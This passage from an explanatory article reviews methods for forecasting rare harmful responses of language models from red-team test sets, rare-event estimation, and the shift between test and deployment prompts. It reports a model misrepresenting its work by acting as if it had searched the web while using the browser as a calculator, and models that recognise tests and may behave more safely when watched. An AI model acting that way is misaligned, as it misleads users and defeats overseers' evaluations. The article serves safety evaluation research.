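The slope $a$ is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, so that $S(Q(n)) = 1/n$. Substituting this into the line gives $-\log n = a\,Q(n) + b$, and therefore

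$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Jones and colleagues print this formula with $\log n - b$ instead of $\log n + b$, which appears to be a sign error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the version derived here.

Since $-\log h = e^{-\psi}$, the harm rate $h_n$ that one prompt in $n$ exceeds satisfies

$$-\log h_n = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}$$

The exponent $1/a$ is negative, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log h_n$ by the same factor below 1.

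Suppose the top 1 in 100 test prompts has a harm rate $h$ of 0.0001 and the top 1 in 1,000 has a rate of 0.001. The values of $-\log h$ are 9.21 and 6.91, so making the prompts ten times rarer multiplies $-\log h$ by 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again for each further tenfold step gives the forecasts.

| Share of prompts with a higher rate | $-\log h$ | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
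| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should therefore have a harm rate of about 2%, 20 times the rate for the 1-in-1,000 prompt. The printed formula would put the 1-in-100 prompt at 97% instead of 0.01%, which also confirms the sign error.

The same line gives the share of prompts above any chosen harm rate. In this example, about 1 prompt in 100 billion would have a rate above 50%. The line also gives an estimate of the chance of at least one harmful response when the model answers each deployment prompt once.

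In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set by least squares. The forecast is sensitive to these few points. If the 1-in-1,000 rate in the example were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would rise from about 2% to about 6%.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts for each topic. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, all now old. Sampling enough responses to measure so many harm rates would have taken too much compute, so most of the experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated exactly in a single pass through the model.

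They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. When they used 900 test prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

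Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (2.4 for the baseline). If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore usually informative but occasionally very wrong.

The probability of one fixed sentence is also a poor substitute for a harm rate. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually 100 per prompt, and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of the highest rate among deployment prompts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when using the highest rate in the test set. When no test prompt had a rate above 50% but a deployment prompt did, the forecast was above 50% three quarters of the time. These rates were high enough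 to measure with a few hundred responses, so the experiment provides little evidence about much rarer harms.

The forecasts can also help a tester choose between attacker models. Jones and colleagues compared a cheap attacker with a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. They used forecasts to predict which would find the riskiest prompt on a fixed budget. The predictions were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. They were right in 79% of the settings where the two attackers' results differed by more than a factor of 100.

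Schwarzer and Niekum got worse results with prompts from real users. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and measured the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest value among 2,050 other prompts.

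Their analysis separates the causes of such errors. Random variation in the top ten scores makes the forecast too high on average, even when the scores follow a perfect line. This happens because the usual convention for placing scores on the line treats the $i$-th highest of $m$ scores as the score that a share $i/(m+1)$ of prompts exceed. It may partly explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. But if high scores become rarer more slowly than the line assumes, the forecast is too low, so the tendency to overestimate is not a dependable safety margin.

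Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the line describes it better. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test part and a large deployment part, then train the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. This training reduced the squared error on new passwords about 60-fold, compared with less than sixfold for training that only lowered the risk. A gentler version of the training reduced the error 3.2-fold on toxic WildChat prompts.

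Such training could make the score less meaningful, because the score covers only the first token of the response and a model could learn to reveal the password later in the response. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer responses from a larger, 4-billion-parameter model. The model revealed the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards.

### Estimating how often a rare input occurs

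Related research looks for rare inputs directly. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates the probability that a random prompt makes a model pick a particular token. The model always picks its most likely token, so all the randomness comes from the prompt. The three models tested are tiny, with one, two and four layers, and each prompt is a string of independently drawn tokens. The target probabilities lie between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion random prompts, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

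Two of the methods use importance sampling over prompts, favouring tokens that raise the target token's score. Like red-teaming, they work only if they find a prompt that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton point out that finding such a prompt can be infeasible even when the probability of the behaviour is easy to estimate. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that makes a cryptographic hash function return a chosen value, but treating the function's output as random gives the right probability.

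Their alternative uses the model's activations from just before it scores the tokens. It splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 prompts, this produces about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model pick the target token. It can be wrong because uncorrelated parts are not necessarily independent. In these experiments, the method did better than a simple extrapolation from a normal distribution but worse than both importance-sampling methods.

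*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out a weakness in this comparison. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and Wu and Hilton's scoring rule gives a zero estimate an infinite penalty. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester would not know.

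Parulekar and Liu's own rule needs no such adjustment. For a true probability $h$ and an estimate $\hat h$, the penalty is

$$h^{\alpha-2}\int_h^{\hat h} (t-h)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily underestimates count relative to overestimates. Setting $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the rule Wu and Hilton used. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the two kinds of error count about equally. The table shows the penalties for a true probability of 1 in 10 million. Its last column uses the value of $\varepsilon$ from Parulekar and Liu's main comparison.

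| Estimate | Wu and Hilton's rule | Rule with $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Ten times too low | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Zero | infinite | about 330 |

They also introduce an estimator that applies splitting to activations. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations from ordinary prompts and draws a population from it. It then keeps the activations that pass a threshold for how close they come to making the model pick the target token, copies them, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below that threshold. Repeating this with higher thresholds eventually reaches activations that do produce the token. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each round, so seven rounds with a tenth surviving each time would give 1 in 10 million.

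On the same three model sizes, the best method depended on the scoring rule. With $\alpha = 1.5$, splitting had the lowest penalty on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's activation method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the activation method did better because its estimates tend to be too high. A tester who mainly fears missing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer that bias.

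Even the reference values are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion is expected only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, which gives a standard error of nearly 50%. The splitting method can also reach activations that no text would produce. Neither study measures harmful responses or uses natural prompts, so it is unclear whether these methods would work in a realistic red-team test.

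### When deployment prompts differ from test prompts

All these methods assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Even when they do, a small test can miss a rare kind of prompt. Suppose, in the worked example, 1 in 20,000 prompts uses an unusual trick that has a harm rate of 50%. A test with 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none of them. The top ten scores would then look the same as before, and the forecast for the riskiest 1 in 100,000 would still be 2% when the true value is at least 50%. A larger test would not help if the source of the test prompts never produces the trick. Prompts from an attacker model that has collapsed onto a few strategies have this problem.

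A test distribution can be very close to the deployment distribution overall and still lack such prompts. Suppose the trick appears in 1 in 100,000 deployment prompts but 1 in a billion test prompts, and the distributions otherwise agree. The forward KL from the deployment distribution to the test distribution is only about 0.00008 nats. A million deployment prompts would include the trick about ten times, while a million test prompts would have a 0.1% chance of including it. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that, however small the KL divergence between two prompt distributions, the risk scores of their rarest prompts can differ by any amount.

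A limit on the largest ratio between the two distributions would give a real guarantee. If the test distribution gives every prompt at least a fraction $c$ of its deployment probability, then

$$\text{average harm rate in deployment} \;\le\; \frac{\text{average harm rate in the test distribution}}{c}$$

In the example, $c$ is 1 in 10,000. To show that the deployment rate is below 1 in a million, a tester would have to show that the test rate is below 1 in 10 billion. This helps explain why Wu and Hilton want to estimate such small probabilities. They suggest using a wide distribution that gives some probability to anything a model might receive in deployment. But it would also include many prompts that nobody would send, so some of the failures testers found would be irrelevant.

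A more practical approach is to take the test prompts from recent use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI replay real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and have a new model write the next response. They used this method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the forecasts with the actual rates after release. The largest error was for using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

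Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without them, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what users asked mattered fairly little between these two releases. Forecasting no change from the previous model did about as well overall as replaying, since many of the rates had barely moved. Replaying was better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

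Forecasts were less accurate when Williams and colleagues replayed older prompts. They were wrong by an average factor of 2.4 with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent traffic. These results are for misbehaviour common enough to be counted, and new product features can lead to kinds of prompt that don't appear in any earlier conversation.

Attackers make past prompts even less representative, because they change their prompts as they learn what works. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts under such changes. They suggest updating the forecasts during deployment with the prompts the model receives. This would at least let developers notice when the highest harm rates start to rise.

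Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 (December 2025) classify transcripts of the model's work as tests or real use. The copies labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real use. The rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. If a model responds more safely when it suspects a test, testing will underestimate its rate of harm in deployment, and drawing more samples in the same test will not correct the error.
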